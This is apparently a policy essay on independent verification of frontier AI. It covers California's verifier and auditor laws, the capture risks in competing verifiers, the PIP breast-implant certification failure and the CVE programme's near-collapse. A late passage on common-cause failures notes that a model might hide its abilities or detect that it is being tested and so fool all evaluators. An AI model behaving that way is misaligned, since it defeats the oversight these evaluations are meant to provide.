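California has created a form of accreditation but not yet a regulatory market, because developers don't have to hire an IVO and the law doesn't set an outcome for IVOs to achieve. Each applicant proposes its own benchmarks and metrics, and the agency judges whether the applicant is competent to use them. The agency must also convene working groups on the standards that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies, so the labs' employees have a say in the criteria for their own assessors, but no vote.

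California may add the missing parts. Newsroom America's *Newsom Unveils Plan for Emergency AI Shutdown Powers and Mandatory Safety Standards* (2026) reports that in November Newsom recommended baseline standards set by the state and independent testing throughout a model's training, development and deployment. His elected successor, Xavier Becerra, promised to move quickly on legislation in January (Newsroom America's *Leaders Back Newsom's AI Safety Framework as Becerra Vows Action in January* (2026)).

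### Other states and Congress

Other states have moved cautiously. According to Fathom (2026), Virginia ordered a legislative commission in April 2026 to study a framework for IVOs, and Connecticut's legislature then passed a voluntary pilot programme in which IVOs would assess products against standards set by the state.

The most demanding version is the Great American AI Act, a draft federal bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released on 4 June. CAISI would license IVOs to monitor frontier models continuously for catastrophic risks, according to Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*. If a model broke the rules or posed an imminent threat, the IVO would notify the US Attorney General and the attorneys general of participating states, who could seek a court order or penalties. California's law does not ensure that anyone has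 both the information and the power to act on a bad result.

In July the same two representatives introduced the FRONTIER Act to create what Fathom (2026) called a competitive marketplace of verifiers. Trahan's revised version has no binding federal safety standards. If it keeps the competing verifiers, they could compete over what counts as safe, which Hadfield and Clark's licences are meant to prevent.

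### Registering the auditors

Newsom signed a second law on the same day, AB 1405, which requires some AI auditors to register with the state. Gadinis suggests that California has already begun to register AI verifiers, but the law allows the agency until 2029 to open the registry. The main dates in the two laws are these:

| Date | What the laws require |
|---|---|
| By 1 January 2028 | The agency publishes its criteria and procedures for designating IVOs |
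| At least 12 months after designation | An IVO submits its first annual report |
| By 1 January 2029 | The agency opens the auditor registry, sets fees and provides a way to report misconduct |
| From 1 January 2029 | Nobody may offer, sell or conduct a covered audit without registering |

The text of the law, in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), defines a covered audit as one that assesses the internal controls, processes or systems a company needs in order to comply with state law. A lab that invites outsiders to test a model for some other reason would probably fall outside it. Once registered, auditors will have several duties:

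- They must stay independent of the company. Reasonable pay for the audit does not count as a conflict by itself, but other financial or business ties can.
- They may not audit their own work, such as a safety process they designed for the company.
- Nobody working on an audit may seek or negotiate a job with the company during it.
- They may not assign anyone who, in the previous 12 months, worked for the company and had a material role in what they are auditing.
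- Their report must describe the audit's limitations, including gaps in the evidence or access.
- They must keep their evidence for ten years, and may not punish employees who report violations.

Accountants can satisfy some of these duties by following their own profession's rules. The ban on job negotiations is stricter than AEF-1, under which METR could keep a team member who was discussing a job with Anthropic. However, an auditor could apply for a job at the company as soon as the audit ended. An earlier draft would have required a 12-month wait.

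The auditor gives the report to the company, and the law does not require anyone to publish it. Auditors register by submitting information about themselves and do not have to pass a test, so registration is not evidence of competence. The California Chamber of Commerce objected in 2025 that a registry without standards would encourage poor audits, according to Citizen Portal's *Committee advances bill to register third‑party AI auditors after split testimony* (2025). The final law partly addresses this by requiring auditors to follow widely recognised standards where appropriate ones exist, but few exist for frontier AI. The agency can investigate complaints, remove an auditor from the registry and refer the case to the Attorney General. Unlike the PCAOB, it has no duty to inspect audits routinely.

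### Does competition protect against capture?

Competition makes the whole system harder to corrupt, because a lab would have to influence several verifiers instead of one. Hadfield and Clark add that verifiers have a reason to expose rivals who cheat, and that a government could supervise five or ten verifiers more easily than a thousand AI companies.

But a lab that can choose its own verifier only needs to find one that is lenient. This is the issuer-pays problem again, and adding verifiers could make it worse by giving labs more to choose from. If the government can detect lenient verifiers and revoke their licences, the rest can compete safely on price. Otherwise, the likely result is the race to the bottom that Gruetzemacher and colleagues predicted.

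Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023), in *Both eyes open*, modelled what would make verifiers invest in good tests. In their model, a high-quality verifier pays for better staff and tools and catches some unsafe companies, while a low-quality one catches none. Companies see how good their verifier is before deciding how safe to be. Without government help, verifiers choose low quality because it is cheaper, and a flat subsidy doesn't change their choice because both types receive it.

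Bova and colleagues recommend that the government pay verifiers unless it discovers that they missed unsafe behaviour they should have caught. They found that paying verifiers a bounty for each unsafe company they catch fails when verifiers are good enough to deter companies. The companies then behave safely, so verifiers earn no bounties to pay for the expensive tests.

Suppose good testing costs a verifier $1 million more per lab than superficial testing, and the government pays the verifier $2 million per lab but withholds the payment if it discovers a missed failure. If the chance of discovery is 30%, superficial testing loses the verifier $0.6 million on average, which is less than the $1 million it saves. Good testing is more profitable only if the chance is above 50%. The government therefore needs its own testers who are good enough to check the verifiers' work.

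The model may also overstate how well competition would work in practice. It matches companies with verifiers, so it leaves out the possibility that labs would look for a lenient one, and it assumes 50 companies and 50 verifiers. Hadfield and Clark warn that only two or three AI companies could hardly sustain a competitive market. With five equal labs and five verifiers, each verifier would have one client on average, and losing that client could put it out of business. With two verifiers, each would have two or three clients, but the government would find it hard to close either one.

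That difficulty weakens the threat to revoke a licence. In 2005 American prosecutors chose not to indict KPMG over illegal tax shelters, partly because they feared destroying another big audit firm three years after Arthur Andersen's collapse. An AI regulator might similarly hesitate to revoke the licence of the only verifier with the staff to assess the largest lab.

The licensing authority can be captured too. The Great American AI Act would give that role to CAISI, whose leaders the administration could dismiss at will in 2026. Officials also stopped CAISI's publications. An administration that wanted easier tests could license a friendly verifier and let the labs move to it, without changing any published standard. California's agency would be independent of the White House, but it would answer to a governor whose state depends on the AI industry for tax revenue.

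Hadfield and Clark suggest three safeguards: limits on each verifier's market share, rules to make switching easier, and regular audits of the results verifiers achieve. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) considers making verifiers' staff sell their shares in AI companies, barring recent lab employees from verifiers' boards, and capping the proportion of staff from the industry. Easier switching can backfire, because it helps a lab leave a strict verifier as well as a bad one. The government could require a lab that switches to publish its old verifier's last findings. Alternatively, it could license several verifiers and assign them to labs at random, as the clearinghouse would. This would keep a variety of methods but give up the competition for customers that is supposed to drive investment in better ones.

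### Breast implants and the European certifiers

Europe has used a similar system for medical devices since the 1990s. European law sets the safety requirements, and national authorities designate private certifiers, known as notified bodies. The manufacturer of a riskier device chooses one from any member state and pays it. Once the device is certified, the manufacturer can sell it throughout the European market.

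The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) hired the German certifier TÜV Rheinland in 1997 for its breast implants. TÜV Rheinland belongs to the tradition of boiler inspectors that Koivula and Tlaie took as their model for AI. For years PIP secretly filled many of its implants with cheap industrial silicone gel instead of the approved medical gel. Several hundred thousand women worldwide received PIP implants. French government inspectors uncovered the fraud in March 2010, after surgeons reported an unusual number of ruptures.

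TÜV Rheinland had examined PIP's design documents and its quality system, the procedures meant to make every implant match the approved design. Its auditors visited PIP eight times between November 1998 and January 2008, always with notice, and PIP's staff hid the industrial gel before they came. The auditors never had the implants tested, and they never inspected the company's business records, which would have shown that PIP was buying far too little approved gel for the number of implants it sold.

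The courts disagreed about whether this made TÜV Rheinland liable:

- In February 2017 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on the case of Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient. It held that certifiers had no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or read business records. They did have to take all necessary steps once they had evidence that a device might not comply. National law would decide whether patients could claim damages.
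- Germany's Federal Court of Justice rejected Schmitt's claim that June because nothing had given TÜV Rheinland sufficient reason for suspicion. In another case in 2020, it accepted that a careless certifier could in principle be liable to patients.
- In France, a court in Toulon held TÜV Rheinland liable in 2013 and an appeal court cleared it in 2015. The country's highest civil court overturned that decision in 2018, and in 2021 the Paris appeal court found that TÜV Rheinland had been negligent.

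The basic problem was that the rules let a certifier do its job without examining the product. A competitor had little commercial reason to make surprise visits or test implants, because doing so would have made it more expensive and less convenient to hire. Manufacturers could also shop around. In 2012 reporters for the *BMJ* and the *Daily Telegraph* posed as the makers of a hip implant with dangerous flaws and found certifiers willing to approve it. There is no good evidence, however, that PIP chose TÜV Rheinland because it was lenient.

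An AI verifier could repeat the mistake of PIP's certifier by approving a lab's safety procedures without testing the models they cover. A lab's records of computing use would be the closest equivalent to PIP's purchase records, and could reveal a training run the lab had not declared. Under SB 813, California's agency will decide whether an IVO has to look at these records.

### Stricter rules, fewer certifiers

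In 2013 the European Commission recommended that certifiers visit manufacturers unannounced at least once every three years, test samples, and compare the raw materials a manufacturer bought with the products it made. Teams from the Commission and other member states began to help inspect the certifiers, making it harder for a lenient national authority to protect them.

A new regulation followed in 2017 and took effect for most devices in May 2021. It made surprise visits compulsory, though only once every five years, and required every certifier to apply again for its designation. Generally, nobody may lead audits of the same manufacturer for more than three years in a row. To limit shopping among certifiers, a manufacturer may not apply to two at once for the same assessment, and must disclose whether another has refused it. If it withdraws an application before a decision, the certifier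 has to tell the others. An AI licensing law could easily copy these rules on shopping, which would be particularly useful in a market with only a few labs.

The stricter rules also reduced the choice of certifiers. About 80 had worked under the old system, but only around 20 had qualified under the new one when it took effect. Manufacturers faced long queues, and in 2023 the EU postponed the deadlines for many older devices to 2027 or 2028 because it feared shortages in hospitals.

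According to Fathom, Miles Brundage said at its December 2025 briefing that the PCAOB's roughly 800 employees probably outnumbered everyone working in AI assurance. If a government set a high standard for AI verifiers, hardly any might meet it, and the government would then have to delay the labs' models, lower the standard or do more of the testing itself.

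## The CVE programme and the risk of a single point of failure

Competing verifiers protect against one body's mistakes only if there are enough of them. Software security has relied on one central body since 1999, the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) programme, which keeps a shared catalogue of security flaws that most of the industry uses. No software company controls it. The programme is probably the best working example of neutral coordination in technology, but in 2025 it came within a day of losing its contract.

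### How a flaw gets its number

Before CVE, each maker of security tools named flaws in its own way, so a company with two scanners could not easily tell whether two warnings concerned the same flaw. CVE gives each flaw one number, such as CVE-2024-43573 for a flaw in Microsoft software (Krebs on Security, *Funding Expires for Key Cyber Vulnerability Database*, 2025).

The MITRE Corporation, a nonprofit that does research for the US government, runs the programme under a contract with the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). CISA is part of the Department of Homeland Security and is separate from CAISI, the AI testing centre. The US government has always been the programme's only funder, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *CVE at a Crossroads*.

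MITRE leaves most of the numbering to others. In April 2025 there were 453 numbering authorities (Hartman, *Statement from Matt Hartman on the CVE Program*). They include technology companies, research organisations and government agencies, and each numbers flaws in its own area. By then the programme had assigned more than 274,000 numbers (Paganini, 2025, *CISA’s 11-Month extension ensures continuity of MITRE’s CVE Program*). Software companies often number flaws in their own products, which is a conflict of interest, but they also know the products best.

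Delegation produces mistakes, which the programme can usually correct. Minutes of the CVE Board (2025) describe an authority that gave new numbers to flaws other authorities had already numbered. Its supervising organisation contacted it, and the authority withdrew the duplicates.

A company needs more than a CVE number to know whether a flaw affects it. NIST, the measurement agency that also houses CAISI, runs the National Vulnerability Database (NVD), which copies each CVE record and adds details. The most useful are a severity score and a machine-readable list of affected products, which scanners use to check whether a company has the flawed product. *Two months and counting* (Alrich, 2024) describes a record without this list as practically useless.

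### The database falls behind

On 12 February 2024 NIST began to slow its analysis of the flaws in its vulnerability database. Garrity, a researcher at the security company VulnCheck, counted 12,720 flaws added since then, of which NIST had not analysed 11,885, or 93%. NIST blamed the growing volume of software and "a change in interagency support", according to The Record's *Vulnerability database backlog due to increased volume, changes in 'support,' NIST says*.

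NIST set itself a deadline of 30 September to clear the backlog. Nextgov/FCW's *NIST may not resolve vulnerability database backlog until early 2025, analysis shows* (2024) reported a July projection from outside NIST that the backlog would be nearly 30,000 vulnerabilities by the end of the year. Nine days before the deadline, VulnCheck (2024) found that NIST had made considerable progress but still had a significant backlog.

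NIST never cleared the backlog. Its staff analysed nearly 42,000 flaws in 2025, 45% more than in any earlier year, but submissions had grown by 263% since 2020, according to NIST (2026). "Our ability to keep up is just not there," a NIST computer scientist told a conference in April 2026, as quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *NIST Drops NVD Enrichment for Pre-March 2026 Vulnerabilities* (2026). That day NIST stopped trying to analyse every flaw. It now gives priority to flaws that attackers are already exploiting and to those in critical software or software the federal government uses. It moved the older backlog into a category called "Not Scheduled".

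Hundreds of organisations share the work of assigning CVE numbers, and they kept issuing them as volumes rose, but the single office that analysed the vulnerabilities fell behind. The backlog was easy to overlook because new records kept appearing in the database. If a record does not list the affected products, a scanner may not flag the vulnerability, and its user may conclude that the company is safe.

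### The contract nearly lapses

On 15 April 2025 MITRE warned that its contract to run CVE would expire the next day. CISA then used an option in the $57.8 million contract to extend it by 11 months, to 16 March 2026 (The Record, *CISA extends CVE program contract with MITRE*), and the service continued without interruption.

Officials and MITRE described the cause differently. Hartman, then a senior CISA official, said the problem was contract administration, not funding. MITRE's vice president said CISA had "identified incremental funding" to keep the work going, which suggests that money was at least part of the problem. The distinction hardly mattered to the people who depended on the catalogue, who had about a day's notice that they might lose it.

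Several groups began to build alternatives:

- Members of the programme's board founded the CVE Foundation, which wanted to move the catalogue to a nonprofit with international governance and several funders, The Record reported.
- Luxembourg's computer incident centre launched a decentralised numbering system, according to The Stack's *CVE board member launches new CVE Foundation after MITRE crisis*.
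- The European Union launched its own vulnerability database in May 2025. It is built on CVE numbers, so it gives Europe a second source of information but does not free it from the American numbering.
- VulnCheck reserved blocks of CVE numbers so that it could keep assigning them if the programme faltered.

Casey Ellis, the founder of the security company Bugcrowd, told The Register that rival catalogues would create "split-standards" and defeat the purpose of having one reference for each flaw. If three catalogues numbered the same flaw differently, somebody would have to maintain a table matching the numbers, and companies would again have the problem that CVE was launched in 1999 to solve.

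CISA has argued that private organisations should not run the programme because they face conflicts of interest and would put shareholder value ahead of national security. This objection is fair for companies but weaker for the CVE Foundation, which is a nonprofit and has no shareholders. However, the Foundation's donors could include software companies that would prefer to have fewer of their products' flaws published.

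### The programme in late 2026

The immediate danger to the programme's funding has passed. In January 2026, minutes of the CVE Board (2026) recorded that there was "no funding cliff in March". CSO Online's *CVE program funding secured, easing fears of repeat crisis* (2026) reports that CISA and MITRE had renegotiated the contract, and that the programme seems to have moved from competing for leftover money to a protected line in CISA's budget. The CVE Foundation is reconsidering its plans as a result.

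But the contract's terms are secret, and one person close to the programme called it "a mystery contract with a mystery number". A board member has repeatedly asked to see it, and MITRE has refused. The board's 24 members include people from Microsoft, Red Hat and other software companies, but the board mostly advises, and MITRE makes the final decisions.

In June, *Planned NDAA amendment would codify CISA’s role in cyber vulnerability program* (DiMolfetta, 2026) described a planned amendment to the annual defence bill that would write CISA's role in the programme into law. The House Rules Committee allowed the House to consider a CVE amendment on 29 June, according to runZero (2026). In August, *A key cybersecurity system is getting a closer look from Congress* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that CISA officials thought such a law could strengthen the programme but warned against rules that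 would make it harder to adapt.

Meanwhile, AI has sharply increased the workload. Mascellino (2026), in *CISA Charts New "Quality Era" for Global CVE Program*, reports that the programme had published more than 67,000 flaws by 18 September and that a forecast put the year's total at 96,000. At its 2025 pace, NIST would leave about 54,000 of those 96,000 unanalysed. CISA published a plan in September to improve the quality of CVE records, but the plan set no targets or deadlines. Starks (2026), in *CISA outlines improvement plan for CVE program*, quotes a VulnCheck executive as saying that many of the proposed measures "can be measured today, but simply aren't shared publicly".

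The numbering authorities are under strain too. One has begun to group several flaws into a single record, citing rising volumes, which disrupts tools that expect one flaw per record, according to August minutes of the CVE Board (2026). The board is also running a pilot in which organisations that use frontier AI to find flaws can number their own discoveries. In October the head of CISA's vulnerability work announced that she was leaving (DiMolfetta, *CISA vulnerability response chief departing agency after nearly six years*, 2026).

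### Where the likeness to AI evaluation ends

The CVE programme mostly names software flaws, while an AI evaluator has to judge whether a model is dangerous. Specialists can usually agree that a flaw exists, because one can show another how to exploit it, but they may disagree about a model's danger even after running the same tests. A lab would also have more reason to fight a failed evaluation than a software company has to fight a new CVE number, because the number does not keep the company's product off the market.

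Researchers also don't need the maker's permission to find flaws in software they have bought or downloaded, but the most important AI tests require access that only the lab can give.

Finally, the CVE catalogue is public and anyone can keep a copy. If MITRE had stopped work in April 2025, the old records would have survived and other organisations could have improvised new numbers, though the result would probably have been confusing. A central AI evaluator's most valuable assets would be its staff, its secret tests and its access to the labs, none of which an outsider could copy in advance. AI also has far fewer organisations able to share the work than CVE's 453. A central AI evaluator would therefore probably be a more dangerous single point of failure than CVE. It could fail everyone at once in at least three ways: by losing its support, by losing its secrets or by making a mistake that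 everyone relies on.

### Loss of money or political support

An evaluator can lose its support suddenly, as CVE nearly did, or gradually, as the vulnerability database did. CAISI's repeated leadership changes in 2026 show that an evaluator can also lose political support while keeping its budget.

If the central evaluator suddenly stopped work, the effect would depend on whether the law required models to be approved before release. If testing were voluntary, labs would release their models untested. If approval were required, every release would halt, and the government would face great pressure to waive the requirement. A law could reduce the damage by naming a substitute evaluator in advance and letting ongoing work continue for a few months on reserve funds.

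A gradual decline could do more harm because fewer people would notice it. Suppose an evaluator has enough staff for six thorough assessments a year and ten models arrive. It can let a queue build up, skip four models, or give each model 60% of the attention it needs. NIST first let its queue grow and later began to skip records, but it labels those it skips, so users can see what is missing. An evaluator that gave every model less attention might keep publishing reports that looked the same as before. An evaluator should therefore publish the length of its queue and the hours it spent on each model.

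Long-term funding is the obvious remedy, and CVE's protected budget line is a modest version of it. Several funders would be safer than one. If four governments funded the evaluator equally and one withdrew, the evaluator would lose 25% of its money but could still run its most important tests.

However, a body that cannot lose its funding has less reason to improve. CVE's users learned little about its performance even while its future was in doubt, and now they have less leverage. If more governments fund an AI evaluator, more of them will want a say in what it tests. CISA's warning about rigid rules would apply even more to AI, where a test can become obsolete within months. A law could set the evaluator's budget and require it to publish, but leave the choice of tests to its staff.

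### Theft from one place

Nguyen and colleagues argue that a body with pre-release access to every frontier lab's models would become one of the world's most valuable targets for espionage. They point out that FINRA, the brokers' regulator, has never produced an examination that was itself a national security asset, but an AI evaluator soon would. A report explaining how a model helped to design a pathogen would help anyone who wanted to design one, as would a list of working attacks on a model's safeguards. Stolen test questions would let a lab train its model to pass the tests.

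Storing every lab's models in one place can make it much more likely that all of them are stolen at once. Suppose five labs each have a 2% chance per year of having their model stolen. If the thefts are independent, the chance that all five are stolen in the same year is about 1 in 300 million. If a central evaluator also stores copies of all five and has the same 2% chance of a breach, that chance rises to at least 1 in 50. The 1 in 300 million figure is too optimistic, since one capable intelligence service might attack every lab, but the evaluator would still make it much easier for that service to steal all five.

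The evaluator can avoid most of this risk by never holding the models. Its staff can work on each lab's own computers, so a thief who stole their passwords would get temporary access that the lab could cut off. But this arrangement also makes it easier for the lab to watch the tests, and possibly to interfere with them.

Findings are harder to keep apart, because comparing them is a large part of a coordinator's job. Under split custody, no single organisation would hold everything. One evaluator could keep the biological findings and another the cyber findings, or two organisations could each hold half of the key needed to open a file. A thief would then have to break into both. But an analyst would also need permission from both, which could delay an urgent warning, and a weakness shared by three labs' models might go unnoticed.

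One compromise would be to follow CVE, where a numbering authority can reserve a number for a flaw while the finder and the software maker keep the details until a fix is ready. An AI coordinator could keep a register that gives each serious finding a number and lists the risk it concerns and the evaluator that holds the details. Someone who stole the register would still learn which labs had problems, but not how to exploit them.

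Tighter secrecy can also change the evaluator's role. Nguyen and colleagues warn that if the body handles its secrets badly, it could become an offshoot of the intelligence agencies without their protections. If it overcorrects by avoiding sensitive subjects, dangerous abilities could go unexamined, and the United States might first learn of them from an adversary.

### An error in the tests everyone uses

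If there is only one test for a hazard, a flaw in it would mislead everyone at once, and labs might train their models to do well on it, as they did for Chatbot Arena. A second and third evaluator should help, but less so if they make the same mistakes.

Reliability engineers have studied this problem in nuclear power plants, where a backup pump is useless if the flood that stops the main pump stops the backup too. Their simplest tool is the beta-factor model. It divides failures into those that strike one component by itself and those with a common cause, which strike all of them together. If Q is the chance that one evaluator misses a hazard, and β (beta) is the share of misses with a common cause, the chance that all n evaluators miss it is roughly

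βQ + ((1 − β)Q)ⁿ

Suppose each evaluator misses a hazard 20% of the time. If three evaluators are fully independent, they all miss it 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.8% of the time. If 30% of misses have a common cause, that cause makes all three miss the hazard 0.3 × 0.2 = 6% of the time. Each evaluator also misses it independently 14% of the time, so all three do so together 0.14 × 0.14 × 0.14, or about 0.3%, of the time. The total is about 6.3%, nearly eight times the rate for fully independent evaluators.

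These figures are illustrative, since nobody has measured either number for AI evaluators. The table extends the example:

| Number of evaluators | All miss it if fully independent | If 30% of misses have a common cause | If 10% do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 4% | 8.0% | 5.2% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 6.3% | 2.6% |
| 5 | 0.03% | 6.0% | 2.0% |

If 30% of evaluators' misses have common causes, adding evaluators cannot bring the risk below 6%. Two evaluators with 10% of their misses from common causes do better than five with 30%. A coordinator with a limited budget should therefore pay to make a second evaluator different from the first before paying for a third.

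The model is crude, because a real common cause might fool two evaluators out of three rather than all of them. But common causes are easy to find in AI. Evaluators may use the same public questions, run them with the same software or share a theory about how an attacker would behave. Other causes lie outside the evaluators. If a lab supplies an AI model that hides its abilities, or the model detects that it is being tested, every evaluator could reach the same wrong answer by different methods. Changing the questions would not help much, but inspecting the model's training records or internal workings might.

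### The price of a second opinion

A second evaluator requires more money and, more importantly, more staff, who are scarce. If five labs each released four models a year and a second assessment cost $1 million, the extra bill would be $20 million a year, twice CAISI's current annual budget. It would make sense to start with the most serious risks, such as pathogens, and leave routine tests to one evaluator.

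More evaluators also raise more false alarms. If three evaluators each wrongly flag a safe model 10% of the time, and their errors are independent, at least one will flag it 27% of the time. Stopping a release on any single alarm would be expensive, and letting the majority decide would sometimes overrule the one evaluator that had found a real danger. A better rule might be for one alarm to trigger a deeper test by a team that took no part in the first round.

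In April 2026, however, NIST stopped routinely giving its own severity score to flaws that the numbering authority had already scored. It made the change to reduce duplication. This was a reasonable way to save time given the backlog, and users can still request a second score. But when a software company numbers and scores a flaw in its own product, NIST no longer routinely checks that score. An AI evaluator short of staff would be tempted to save time in the same way, by not routinely checking labs' own test results.

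Using different tests also means that readers again cannot compare scores. AI evaluators could limit this problem by following the European vulnerability database, which uses the same CVE numbers as the American one but presents its own information. They could agree on names for model versions and hazards, and on how to report test conditions, but design their tests separately. Readers could then see when two evaluators had examined the same model for the same danger and disagreed. The names would still come from one place, but copying and restarting a list of names is much easier than replacing a team of testers with access to unreleased models.
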